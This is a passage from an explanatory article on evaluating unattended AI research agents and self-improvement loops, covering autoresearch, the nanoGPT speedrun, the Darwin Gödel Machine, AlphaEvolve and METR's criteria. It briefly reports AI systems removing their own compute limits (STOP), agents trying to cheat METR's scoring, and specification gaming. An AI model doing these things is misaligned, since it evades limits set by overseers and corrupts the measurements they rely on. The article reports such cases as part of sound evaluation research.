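# Evaluating long-horizon autonomous AI research and self-improvement loops

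## How an unattended research run works

An unattended research run is one continuous attempt by an AI agent to solve a research problem by experiment, without human direction, for hours, days or weeks. The agent is a language model that uses tools to edit code, launch jobs on a computer and read the results. A common task is to make a small language model train faster or better. AI companies and outside evaluators follow these runs closely because large models are developed through the same kind of work, so an agent that did it well could speed up the development of its own successors. Whether a particular result is evidence that an agent could do this depends on details of the set-up that a headline number leaves out.

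The best-known example is autoresearch, a small project published in March 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla. It consists of a page of instructions for an agent and a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model on a single GPU (the type of processor used for training).

### The experiment cycle

In *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), three files matter. prepare.py downloads the text, splits it into tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and predicts) and contains the code that computes the score. The agent may not edit this file. It works in train.py, where it can change anything, including the model, the training loop and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the model's weights after each batch of text). The human writes the instructions in plain English in program.md.

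*Karpathy's Autoresearch*, an online lesson, describes the loop that program.md prescribes. The agent checks which version of the code it is on, edits train.py to try an idea, and saves the edit in git, a version-control tool. It then trains the model for five minutes and searches the output for the validation loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it did not train on. If the job crashed, the agent reads the end of the log and either fixes the bug or abandons the idea. It adds a row to a table of results. If the loss has fallen, the agent keeps the edited script as the new starting point. Otherwise, it uses git to restore the last good version and tries something else. The agent has instructions to keep running these five-minute experiments forever.

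The original script processes 524,288 tokens per weight update. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents working on the same task, one of which halved that batch size. The model then received about twice as many updates from nearly the same amount of text, and the loss fell from 0.99476 to 0.98573. Several later changes lowered the loss by only 0.0005 to 0.002 each. The team's final loss was 0.97769, so halving the batch accounted for more than half of the total improvement.

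The unit of these losses is bits per byte. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and so to a text as a whole. If a text is B bytes long (in English a byte is about one letter) and the model gives it probability p, then

bits per byte = −log₂(p) / B

A model that gave all 256 possible bytes equal probability would score 8 bits per byte. A score of 1 means the model gives the correct next byte a probability of one half, on geometric average over the text. Loss per token is more common, but it depends on the vocabulary, because a model with longer tokens makes fewer and harder predictions. Karpathy chose bits per byte to compare changes to the model's design fairly.

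Karpathy's five-minute limit applies to each experiment, excluding start-up time, and allows about twelve experiments an hour. The whole run also has a limit, which its organisers may set in hours, GPU time, experiments or tokens the agent uses. The fixed time per experiment makes results comparable whatever the agent changes, since a bigger model has to make up for its slower steps within the same five minutes. The drawback is that the agent finds the model that does best after five minutes of training on one kind of GPU, and Karpathy warns that results from different machines are not comparable.

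That warning matters for the baseline, the solution the agent starts from and must beat. The unmodified script scored 0.9979 at the start of one of Karpathy's sessions and 0.99476 in *AutoScientists*. The difference of 0.003 is larger than several of the gains the agents later made, so anyone who repeats the test has to measure the baseline again on their own hardware.

The scaffold, which many sources call a harness, is everything around the model that lets it work in this way. In autoresearch it consists only of program.md, git, the table of results, and a coding tool such as Claude Code or Codex that turns the model's output into edits and commands. Longer runs need a larger scaffold. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks of work by agents on a similar task. The company wrote separate files for the rules, the goal and the current plan,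 and another file served as a durable log. A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the coding tool compresses the earlier part of a session that exceeds the limit. The agent could then use the log to find where it had left off.

### What Karpathy's runs produced

Press accounts often merge two different runs. In the overnight run, VentureBeat reports, the agent completed 126 experiments and cut the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte. This means the average probability of the correct next byte rose from about 50.1% to 51.1%. According to adlrocha's *Auto-research*, the session lasted 10.5 hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre GPU, which works out at twelve experiments an hour. When a user asked whether anyone would notice a drop in loss of that size, Karpathy replied that the aim was performance for a given amount of computation, and that "these are real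 and substantial gains".

The other run lasted two days and used a 12-layer model from nanochat, Karpathy's compact code for training language models. The agent tried about 700 changes, and about 20 helped. Karpathy then applied those to a 24-layer model and measured how long training took to match GPT-2, the language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The time fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. According to adlrocha, the original training of GPT-2 took 168 hours and cost about $43,000.

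This is better evidence than the overnight figure, because the agent picked its changes on a small model and Karpathy measured them on a large one. A change that had helped the small model only by luck would probably have done nothing for the large one. Most of the agent's changes fixed oversights in code that Karpathy had thought was already well tuned by hand. According to *Karpathy Agent Portends AI Final Boss Battle*, the agent corrected settings of the AdamW optimizer, tuned a schedule that Karpathy had left untuned, and added regularization (a restraint on the size of weights) to a part of the model that lacked it.

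Some gains did not last. Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, reproduces the chart of an early session in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments. They include the halved batch and a 5% warmup, a short phase at the start of training in which the optimizer takes smaller steps. In a Hacker News thread that simonpure started, a reader pointed out that the last improvement on the chart came from changing the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed fixes the random choices in a training job, such as the starting values of the weights. Changing it does not improve the training method, but the loss had gone down, so the agent kept the change under the loop's rules.

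In a later session, neither the warmup nor seed 137 helped. Karpathy commented that "these things are fragile," as quoted by adlrocha. The cause is noise, the variation in a measured result when nothing of substance has changed. Most of it comes from the seed, but Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* notes that the same code with the same seed still ends at a slightly different loss each time, because GPUs do not repeat their calculations exactly. An agent that keeps every apparent improvement will therefore keep some changes that scored better only by chance, along with the real improvements.

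### The rules of the nanoGPT speedrun

Autoresearch fixes the training time, and the agent tries to reach the lowest loss. The nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest that Keller Jordan set up in 2024, instead fixes the loss, and entrants try to reach it with the least training. Much of the evidence on unattended runs comes from this contest, because human programmers had spent many months on it before agents joined.

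The contestants must train a GPT with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) took that target from Karpathy's earlier reproduction of GPT-2, which needed 45 minutes on eight H100s to reach it. The loss is cross-entropy per token, in natural logarithms, so it is not on the same scale as bits per byte. A loss of 3.28 means the correct next token gets an average probability of e^(−3.28), or about 1 in 27.

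On the wall-clock track, the score is training time on eight H100s. Contestants may change almost anything, including the model's architecture, the batch size, the optimizer and the low-level code that runs on the GPU. They may not change the stream of training and validation text, and Jordan also banned certain compiler settings that save seconds of training but add half an hour of preparation. Because results are noisy, a submission must include enough repeated training runs to show, at p < 0.01, that the mean loss is no higher than 3.28. This means that if the true mean were above 3.28, results this good would occur less than 1% of the time.

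The optimizer track, also called Track 3, is narrower. The model's architecture and the data stay fixed, and contestants may change only the optimizer, its schedules, the initial weights and some related hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, chosen before training starts). The score is the number of training steps, or weight updates, needed to reach 3.28, and there is no time limit. A faster GPU gives no direct advantage, so results from different laboratories are easier to compare than on the wall-clock track.

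The number of steps a recipe needs depends on how strictly the result is checked. The contest accepted a tuned baseline for this track at 3,250 steps. In its own tests of agents, Prime Intellect trains each recipe on eight fixed seeds that the agent cannot change and requires a mean loss below 3.27859, a threshold that a recipe would pass by luck alone about one time in a thousand. The same baseline needs 3,290 steps to meet that standard. The 40-step difference matters because the best agent in the company's two-week experiment of May 2026 beat the human record by 60 steps, reaching 2,930 against 2,990.

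Every accepted record on the wall-clock track is public, with its code, date and contributors. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The changes behind these records vary widely. One early record introduced Muon, an optimizer that developers of much larger models later adopted, and another came from upgrading a software library. Four of the 77 records list an AI agent as a contributor alongside a human.

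Progress has since come in small steps. In May 2026, the student submission *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds. Wang (2026) reported that an AI system from the company Recursive lowered it from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June.

### What to ask of a reported gain

The value of a result from an unattended run depends on whether the gain is real, whether it is new, what produced it, what a human would have achieved, and whether it feeds back into the agent.

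The change of seed shows why the agent's own log is not enough to establish whether a gain is real. The log correctly recorded a lower loss, but only for one run. Someone has to retrain the final version several times with seeds that played no part in choosing it, preferably testing it on validation text that the agent has not already used hundreds of times. Users of autoresearch worried from the first days that so many experiments would "spoil" the existing validation set.

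Novelty matters only for some claims. Halving the batch size is an old idea, but it still improved Karpathy's model. A claim that agents can invent methods is harder to test on the speedrun, because the winning code is public and may be in a model's training data. METR adds that starting the agent from the latest record removes only the most direct form of this problem, since the ideas behind future records may already be in the published literature.

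Critics of autoresearch told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search over model designs and settings that laboratories have used for years. Kahn (2026) reports in *'The Karpathy Loop'* that Karpathy called the older methods far weaker, because an agent can write arbitrary code and learn from its previous experiments. In the Hacker News thread, he also conceded that many of the agent's changes looked like tuning of existing settings. The dispute calls for a controlled comparison, and *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) provides a design for one. It tests nine search methods by having each tune the same small model in five-minute trials. Four of the methods are classical, and the rest use a language model wholly or in part. A similar comparison that holds the model constant can separate the contribution of the scaffold.

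Karpathy had tuned the code himself before his two-day run, but nobody gave a skilled engineer the same starting script, GPUs and time, so the 11% saving can't be compared with a human result. The speedrun allows a better comparison. METR suggests starting an agent from a chosen record and comparing its progress with what people achieved from the same point. This comparison is still rough because the public history omits failed attempts and the hours spent on them.

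A research loop is self-improving only if its results feed back into the agent that runs it. In autoresearch, the agent was a large commercial model, and the model it improved was, as Kahn points out, a different and much smaller one. After 700 changes, nanochat trained faster, but the agent was no more capable than before.

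## What turns a research run into self-improvement

A research run becomes part of a self-improvement loop when its product improves whatever does the research in the next round, whether that is a single agent, a whole laboratory, or something in between. Karpathy's two-day run would have met this condition only if its changes had produced a better version of the commercial model inside the agent and that version had carried out the next run.

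In a self-improvement loop, the agent becomes better at making edits as the run goes on. An agent that never changes can still improve the same program over hundreds of edits, but that is ordinary optimisation. Four kinds of loop could work this way. They differ in which part of the agent changes, which parts stay fixed, and who or what judges the change.

### An agent that rewrites its own scaffold

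The scaffold is the cheapest part of an agent to change, since it is ordinary code and needs no training. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, gave an early demonstration with GPT-4. They began with a short program, the improver, which receives a piece of code and a function that scores it. The improver asks GPT-4 for better versions of the code and returns the one with the highest score. The researchers then had the improver work on its own source code:

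Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds and L is the language model. The function û gives the average score of the solutions an improver produces on a set of test tasks. The improver produced in one round does the rewrite in the next. GPT-4 and the scoring function stay fixed.

The main test task was finding a hidden rule about strings of bits from examples, some of them wrongly labelled. Across five runs with GPT-4, the average score on new instances rose over one to three rounds. With the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, it fell. The researchers also tested an improver from the fourth round on five tasks not used to develop it. It beat the original on all five, but the margins varied widely. The score rose from 21.2% to 75.1% on 3-SAT, a classic logic problem, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about placing facilities at the lowest cost.

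In STOP, the improver's prompt at first contained the limits on how much computation it could use, and GPT-4 removed them in later rounds. Zelikman and colleagues then moved the limits into the scoring function, outside the code under revision. They do not call STOP full recursive self-improvement, because GPT-4 itself never changed. They also point out that an improver that does better on the test tasks is not necessarily better at improving itself.

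*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger loop built on the same principle. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Since nobody can prove this for a real AI agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each rewrite on coding problems. This choice rests on the assumption that an agent that codes better should also be better at modifying itself, because rewriting an agent is a coding task.

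In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. OpenAI's o1 model reads the log of a problem that the parent failed to solve and describes one general improvement. The parent then makes that improvement to its own code, producing a child. The system tests the child on ten coding problems to check that it can still edit code. If it can, the system adds it to the archive and tests it on 50 more problems, then tests the strongest children on a larger set.

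The system chooses parents at random, with a weight for each agent of

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n)

where α is the share of problems the agent solves and n is the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 20% and has no children gets a weight of about 0.05. So does one that solves 50% and has nine. Weak agents therefore keep a real chance of becoming parents, and this mattered in practice: the line that led to the best agent twice passed through a child that scored worse than its parent.

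On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Among other changes, the agents learned to view and edit parts of a file instead of the whole, and to make several attempts at a problem and choose the best. The underlying models and the rules for the archive and for choosing parents stayed fixed. The scores came from the benchmarks' own tests.

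The most useful evidence comes from runs in which researchers switched off one part of the system. The Polyglot figures here are for the 50 exercises used during the search.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

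When the original agent made every edit, the SWE-bench score still rose from 20% to 39%, so ordinary optimisation can account for 19 of the 30 points the full system gained. The other 11 are evidence of self-improvement. The improved agents also seem to have been more reliable editors. In the full system, 51.3% of the child agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit. It is unclear how much the 39% would vary between runs, because Zhang and colleagues report repeats only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

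Later systems have changed what the agent may edit and how the loop selects agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents lets the agent rewrite the modification procedure too. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which ranks agents by the success of all their descendants. An agent with a high score may still produce poor successors, so this ranking addresses the warning in the STOP paper more directly.

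Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) moved the loop from coding to AI research in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*. At the company Weco AI, they had one research agent rewrite the scaffold of another. The editor was Weco's own product, which people had spent two years developing, while the agent it revised began as a much simpler program. Each version of that agent worked on a set of research tasks with a fixed dollar budget, and the system graded its solutions on data the agent had never seen. In eight days the editor proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of Weco's product.

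The editor never changed during the eight days, so by the condition used here, one research agent was optimising another, although the researchers call this recursive self-improvement. To find out whether the improved agent was also a better improver, they ran what they call an ignition test. The version accepted at step 47 was the editor in three new runs, and Weco's product was the editor in three more, all from the same starting point. The average final grade was 0.780 with the improved agent and 0.782 with the product. The improved agent reached its final level after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the product. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because there were only three runs on each side.

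*The Meta-Agent Challenge* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests a single step of such a loop. It gave coding agents 12 or 24 hours to build a new agent around a smaller, fixed model, then tested the new agent on hidden problems in mathematics, science, programming or computer administration. Only 5 of the 39 combinations of model and subject beat the human-built baseline on average, and one of those did so by 0.002. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. On the software engineering problems, agents built by Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.600, 0.512 and 0.216, while the better of two human-built scaffolds averaged 0.637. The new agents did not build further agents, so the challenge measures whether a model can build a better agent but not whether that agent would improve the next one.

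### AI-written code that speeds up later training

An AI system can also improve its successors indirectly, by making them cheaper to train. The best-known case is Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It uses two versions of Gemini, Google's language model, to propose changes to a program. An automated evaluator runs and scores each new program, and the best go into a database that supplies examples for later prompts. People still choose the problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that they also write the instructions, provide the initial code and build the evaluator.

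AlphaEvolve found a faster way to divide up a large matrix multiplication used in Gemini's training. This made one kernel, a low-level program that runs on the chip, 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also improved job scheduling in Google's data centres, which recovers 0.7% of the company's computing resources on average.

The gap between 23% and 1% follows from a simple rule. If a part that takes a fraction f of the total time becomes s times faster, the new total, as a share of the old, is

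1 − f + f/s

With s = 1.23 and a total of 0.99, f is about 0.05. The kernel took up around 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. Savings of 1% also compound slowly, and it would take 69 in succession to double training speed.

Making a Gemini model 1% cheaper to train does not make it better at writing code. The saving leads to self-improvement only if Google spends it on a stronger model or more experiments, and a later AlphaEvolve then uses the result. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve has sped up the training of the models it runs on, but does not measure whether those models went on to find larger savings. Its follow-up a year later, *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes regular use in designing the company's AI chips, and a method of managing cache memory that took two days to find instead of months. It gives no new figure for Gemini's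 training time.

### An agent that trains its successor

An agent could instead change the model itself. In the full loop, the agent trains a new model, which replaces the old one in the scaffold, and the resulting agent trains the next. The weights change while the hardware and the final test stay fixed. PostTrainBench and AI4AI-Bench each cover one step of this process. In PostTrainBench, agents turn a raw language model into a useful assistant.

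In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the training algorithm is the most important thing for an agent to improve. Faster low-level code eventually reaches the limits of the hardware, and the supply of human text is finite. A better algorithm benefits every later training run, including the one that produces the next agent. They cite Adam, a widely used optimizer, as an invention that has continued to benefit later training runs. This argument is a reason to think algorithms could matter most, but it is not evidence that agents can keep finding better ones.

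The benchmark contains ten research projects, each with its own training algorithm and model. An agent has four hours on one GPU to change the code, with a quick approximate test to guide it. The organisers then run the submitted code from the beginning for up to 12 hours and score the result with an evaluator the agent never had access to. They run and score the original code the same way. On the common scale, 0 stands for a model that has learned nothing useful, 0.1 for the original algorithm and 1 for a perfect result.

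Across 290 attempts by agents based on six models, the mean score was 0.166. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average, 0.250, closing about a sixth of the gap between the original algorithm and a perfect score. These averages understate the agents' performance because a perfect score is impossible on some tasks. One task, for example, would require a model to predict every word of a text with certainty. The number of low scores is more telling: 124 of the 290 attempts scored below 0.1, which means the agent either made the project worse or produced no usable model.

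Chi and colleagues also had a language model classify what each submission changed. Of 263 submissions with a classifiable change, 141 changed only run settings, such as length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example through a new loss function or different training data. Their mean score was 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the first group. Stronger models changed the learning method more often, so the higher scores may not be due to the change itself. When the organisers raised the models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning method rose from 8% to 64%, and the mean score rose from 0.094 to 0.196.

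An agent can get a high score without producing a gain that would carry over to its successor. One project trains a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from rewards for its own attempts at a puzzle. Several agents got a perfect score by generating many boards, labelling every step with the best move and training the model to copy the answers. This works only where a program can already compute the right answer, so it would be of little use for training a general model on unsolved problems. The models in the benchmark are also far too small to replace the agents that trained them.

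### A laboratory's whole research process

In the widest loop, the worker is an AI laboratory, including its staff. To build each generation of models, the laboratory uses the previous one to help write code, prepare data, run experiments and choose what to try next. Scaffolds, training code and models can all change at once, but the supply of chips and the length of a large training run change much more slowly. People decide which findings to trust and which model to build, so no single evaluator judges the result.

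The rule that limited AlphaEvolve's saving applies here too. If agents did half of a laboratory's work instantly and the other half took as long as before, research would go only twice as fast. It therefore matters which half they can do. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Estimating how much a whole laboratory is speeding up requires its internal records.

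### The arithmetic of compounding

In Karpathy's two-day experiment, training time fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a speed-up of 2.02/1.80, or about 1.12. Suppose the agent had instead made itself faster at research by the same factor, and that the loop then continued with the same gain every round. Successive speed-ups multiply, so ten rounds would give a total speed-up of (2.02/1.80)^10, or about 3.2.

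The gain may also shrink as the easiest improvements run out, or grow as the worker gets better at finding new ones. Let r be the speed-up in the first round, and let each later round yield q times the logarithmic gain of the round before. The total after n rounds is then

r^((1 − qⁿ)/(1 − q))

When q is less than 1, the total cannot exceed r^(1/(1 − q)), however long the loop runs. With q = 0.5, the limit is r², or about 1.26.

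| Gain relative to the previous round (q) | After 1 round | After 2 | After 5 | After 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.9 | 1.12 | 1.24 | 1.60 | 2.12 | 3.17 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.26 | 1.78 | 3.17 | none |
| 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.27 | 2.02 | 6.28 | none |

Every row has the same result after one round, so a single round gives an estimate of r but not of q, which mostly determines the long-run outcome. A second round helps only a little, because the last three rows then differ by only about 1% from one to the next. Noise can easily hide that difference, even though the rows end up very far apart. A larger first-round gain doesn't settle the long-run outcome either. A loop that starts with a speed-up of 1.5 and halves its logarithmic gain each round levels off at 2.25, and ten equal rounds of 1.12 overtake it.

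### What to measure over several rounds

To estimate q, an evaluator has to record the gain in each round separately, in a unit that can compound, such as the time, computation or money needed to reach a fixed result. A benchmark percentage is unsuitable because it cannot go above 100. The Darwin Gödel Machine went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, so it could not gain another 30 points twice, regardless of how its ability to improve itself changed.

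The evaluator also needs a second series of rounds in which the original agent makes all the edits with the same budget. Without it, the evaluator cannot distinguish self-improvement from ordinary optimisation. Each series needs several repeats because errors carry over from round to round. Srikanth and colleagues warn that if noise leads the system to accept a harmful rewrite, every later version builds on it.

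The resources each round uses matter as much as the gain. In the eight-day run, the system accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The first two improvements took six proposals in all, and the next five took 79, or about 16 each. Every proposal went through the same resource-intensive tests, so each improvement took more resources as the run went on. If each round in the example above brought a speed-up of 1.12 but used twice the resources of the last, ten rounds would use 1,023 times as much as the first. If each speed-up instead shortened all later rounds, an unlimited number of rounds would fit into about nine times the length of the first. No real loop could keep this up, because a faster agent still has to wait for its training jobs to finish.

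Gains must also carry over to tasks outside the loop. The agent that the Darwin Gödel Machine developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's 14.2%. The agent developed on Polyglot showed a smaller gain on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the original's 20.0%. Changing the underlying model gave mixed results. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent developed on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of SWE-bench problems, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. With the same model, the agent developed on Polyglot scored 36.8% on Polyglot, compared with the original's 35.6%. Weco's final agent did better, matching or beating the human-built product on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the loop.

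*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this check at several levels. Three self-improving systems each practised on six text-based games, giving 18 pairings of system and game. The study then tested them on new versions of the same game, on harder versions, and on a different game that calls for the same main skill. Scores rose in 16 pairings on new versions, in 14 on harder versions and in only 9 on a different game. In 8 pairings, the system did worse when it replayed a game it had practised on.

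Xu and colleagues count a gain as self-improvement to the extent that it persists on unfamiliar tasks. This check is necessary, but an agent could pass it without getting any better at rewriting agents. The tasks outside the loop should therefore include improving agents, as in Weco's ignition test.

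## Choosing the task, the starting point and the human comparison

Before a run starts, the evaluator has to choose a problem, a starting solution and a budget for the agent. These choices determine whether anyone can compare the result with what people would have achieved on the same budget.

### A fixed score or open-ended work

Autoresearch and the speedrun both give the agent a number to improve, so a program can grade every attempt. A continuous score also carries more information than a pass-or-fail grade, because it distinguishes a 1% gain from a 2% gain. METR notes that evaluators therefore need fewer runs to tell two models apart.

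Tasks with a fixed metric leave out much of AI research, such as designing good tests, because it has no agreed number to improve. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A high score on a fixed metric is therefore direct evidence of how well a model optimises, but only indirect evidence of how well it does the rest of research.

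### METR's eight criteria

In July 2026, METR listed eight criteria for a suitable optimisation problem and starting point, and considered how well the nanoGPT speedrun meets them.

| Criterion | Why it matters | The nanoGPT speedrun |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The problem resembles research on the most advanced models | Success elsewhere may not carry over | Large models now use its Muon optimizer, but its own model is far smaller |
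| 2. The score is well defined | With several competing goals, no single number captures progress | Training time to a fixed loss |
| 3. Progress is regular | Rare breakthroughs make the return on effort hard to estimate | Fairly regular over the past year |
| 4. Data exist on human effort | The agent's gain needs something to stand beside | Public records, plus interviews with contributors |
| 5. Progress is cheap to check | Noisy results need many repeats | Training takes under two minutes, but needs repeating |
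| 6. The starting version contains little work by agents | Earlier agents may have taken the gains this one could find | Record 78 contains some |
| 7. The agent does not know later solutions | It could copy them | Depends on the record and the model |
| 8. The developer has not trained the model on the problem | Practice would distort the result | Unknown, since OpenAI and Anthropic have not disclosed this |

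METR considers the first criterion the most important. The other seven limit the choice to problems that are practical to measure, which could make agents look more useful than they are. Realistic tasks are often expensive to check. For example, the value of a change to frontier model training may become clear only after millions of dollars of computation, so laboratories test such changes on small models first.

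A well-defined score also has to be hard to fake. Agents tried to cheat on early versions of METR's task, so METR moved the scoring out of their reach. The agent now edits a single file. A protected program times the run, checks that the model starts untrained, and calculates the loss from the model's predictions. The agent therefore cannot stop the timer, load a model it trained earlier or report an invented loss.

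### A weak or a strong starting point

A weak starting point leaves many easy gains, so even a modest agent will show progress, though most of it may come from applying known techniques. In its study of the speedrun's history, METR found that the first 20 records mostly imported or adapted existing ideas, while a third of the later ones introduced new ideas. METR also estimates that a 1% speed-up took around $200 of human labour before record 19 and about $2,500 after it.

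A strong starting point tests whether an agent can find what experts missed. It also separates strong models from weaker ones, as in a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible. According to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, Anthropic's Fable improved a version that the company Hiverge had already optimised, mainly by changing image sizes during training in a new way. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 found nothing new to add to that version, though they did improve an older record, mostly through minor modifications. An evaluator using only the older record would have seen all three models improve it. The disadvantage of a strong starting point is that real gains may be too small to distinguish from noise.

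The age of the starting point matters separately from its strength, and METR's sixth and seventh criteria conflict on how old it should be. METR first tried record 12, from November 2024, but did not use those runs as evidence because it found signs that the models knew about later records. It then chose record 78, from March 2026. None of the models showed knowledge of later records when asked, but at least one earlier improvement, record 72, had come from an AI agent.

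METR explains why this matters with its apple-picking model. Suppose agents can reach only the low apples on a tree, while people can reach all of them. An agent does well at first and then stalls, and a second run does not double the gain because the first has already taken the same apples. Earlier agents likewise use up gains that would have been available to later ones. METR therefore expects an agent's performance relative to people to depend on how much agents have already spent on the problem, but not on how much people have. Starting an agent from a recent record may therefore understate what it could do on a problem that no agent had worked on.

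No public record avoids this conflict completely. As agents contribute more records and new models train on more recent text, fewer records will meet both criteria. METR suggests measuring several hard problems instead of relying on one.

### Hours, tokens, experiments or dollars

A limit in hours is easy to enforce, but the amount of work an agent can do in an hour depends on its hardware. METR gave its agents four machines with eight GPUs each, which let them work in parallel and spend money on the language model about twice as fast as in earlier runs on a single machine. A token limit avoids this problem but doesn't count the cost of experiments, which made up 70–90% of the total cost in most of METR's runs. A limit on the number of experiments works for comparing search methods whose trials are all the same length, but not for a task in which the agent can choose between a one-minute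 test and a one-day test.

A cost in dollars covers both tokens and GPU time and can be compared with wages. METR prefers dollars because a laboratory has to decide whether to spend its money on people or agents. Prices change, so a report that uses dollars should also give the hours, tokens and GPU time.

An agent may not use its whole budget, whatever unit the budget is set in. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports on 665 runs by seven models on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours. In 66% of the runs the agent chose to stop, typically after about a third of the time allowed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro usually stopped after about a fifth. These two models ranked lowest when the researchers divided each model's gain by the time allowed, but they were the top two when the researchers divided it by the time the model spent working.

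Both rankings are valid. The gain per run matters to someone who gives an agent 12 hours and collects the result, while the gain per working hour matters more to someone who can restart the agent whenever it stops. The evaluator should decide in advance whether the scaffold lets the agent stop early, and report both the time allowed and the time worked. Early stops can also flatten curves of average progress. Zheng and colleagues attribute 28% of the late flattening on AutoLab to runs that had ended, and the rest to slower progress in runs that continued.

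Agents may also plan around the time limit. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) ran an agent called Malena under several time limits, changing only the limit in the prompt and the reminders of the time left. Malena's scores at the same elapsed time differed considerably between limits. The score two hours into a 12-hour run is therefore not a reliable substitute for the score from a 2-hour run, in which the agent may have explored less and settled on a solution sooner.

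### Why one time limit can mislead

RE-Bench, a set of seven research-engineering tasks published in 2024, compared agents with human experts over several time budgets. The agents were ahead at 2 hours and behind at 32. In PaperBench (2025), which asks agents to reproduce published papers, agents also led early and people later overtook them. If either comparison had used a single time budget, its length would have determined whether agents or people appeared to be better researchers.

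Newer agents keep improving for much longer, although not on every task. In *ResearchGym* (2026), gains levelled off after about nine hours, and agents spent much of the remaining budget on retries, debugging and similar experiments. Later runs on the speedrun's optimizer track continued to improve for days. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers 153 runs by 18 models, all starting from the 3,290-step baseline. The table gives several models' best results after one day and overall.

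| Model | Best after 24 hours (steps) | Best overall (steps) | Days for the overall best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3, with Prime Intellect's scaffold | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 3,100 | 3,058 | 3.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 3,120 | 3,105 | 2.0 |

After a day, Fable 5 was only 35 steps ahead of Opus 5 and had made only half of its total improvement. Opus 4.8 was 60 steps behind Sonnet 5 then but finished 87 steps ahead. The runs lasted different lengths of time, so the final column of steps is not a fair ranking either. An evaluator needs the whole improvement curve, or at least several points at equal cost.

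The ranking of scaffolds can also change over the course of a run. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) compared three scaffolds on machine-learning competitions, all using the model GLM-5. Codex was especially strong in the first few hours, but AiScientist overtook it later in the budget.

### How scores grow over 12 hours and more

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, measures this growth on 134 tasks, each allowing at least 12 hours of work. The tasks include scientific data analysis, software, formal mathematics and games. The agent can test its work locally and submit versions to a separate judge, which scores them on hidden cases. The organisers also score the work at regular intervals without showing the agent the result. Five models attempted every task three times.

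Claude Opus 4.8, the strongest of them, averaged 39.0 points out of 100 after 2 hours, 45.7 after 4, 49.8 after 8 and 51.3 after 12. It earned about three quarters of its final score in the first sixth of the time. A 2-hour test would have ranked the five models correctly on average, since their order was the same then as after 12 hours.

The average best score S after t hours closely follows a curve that the study calls log-sigmoid:

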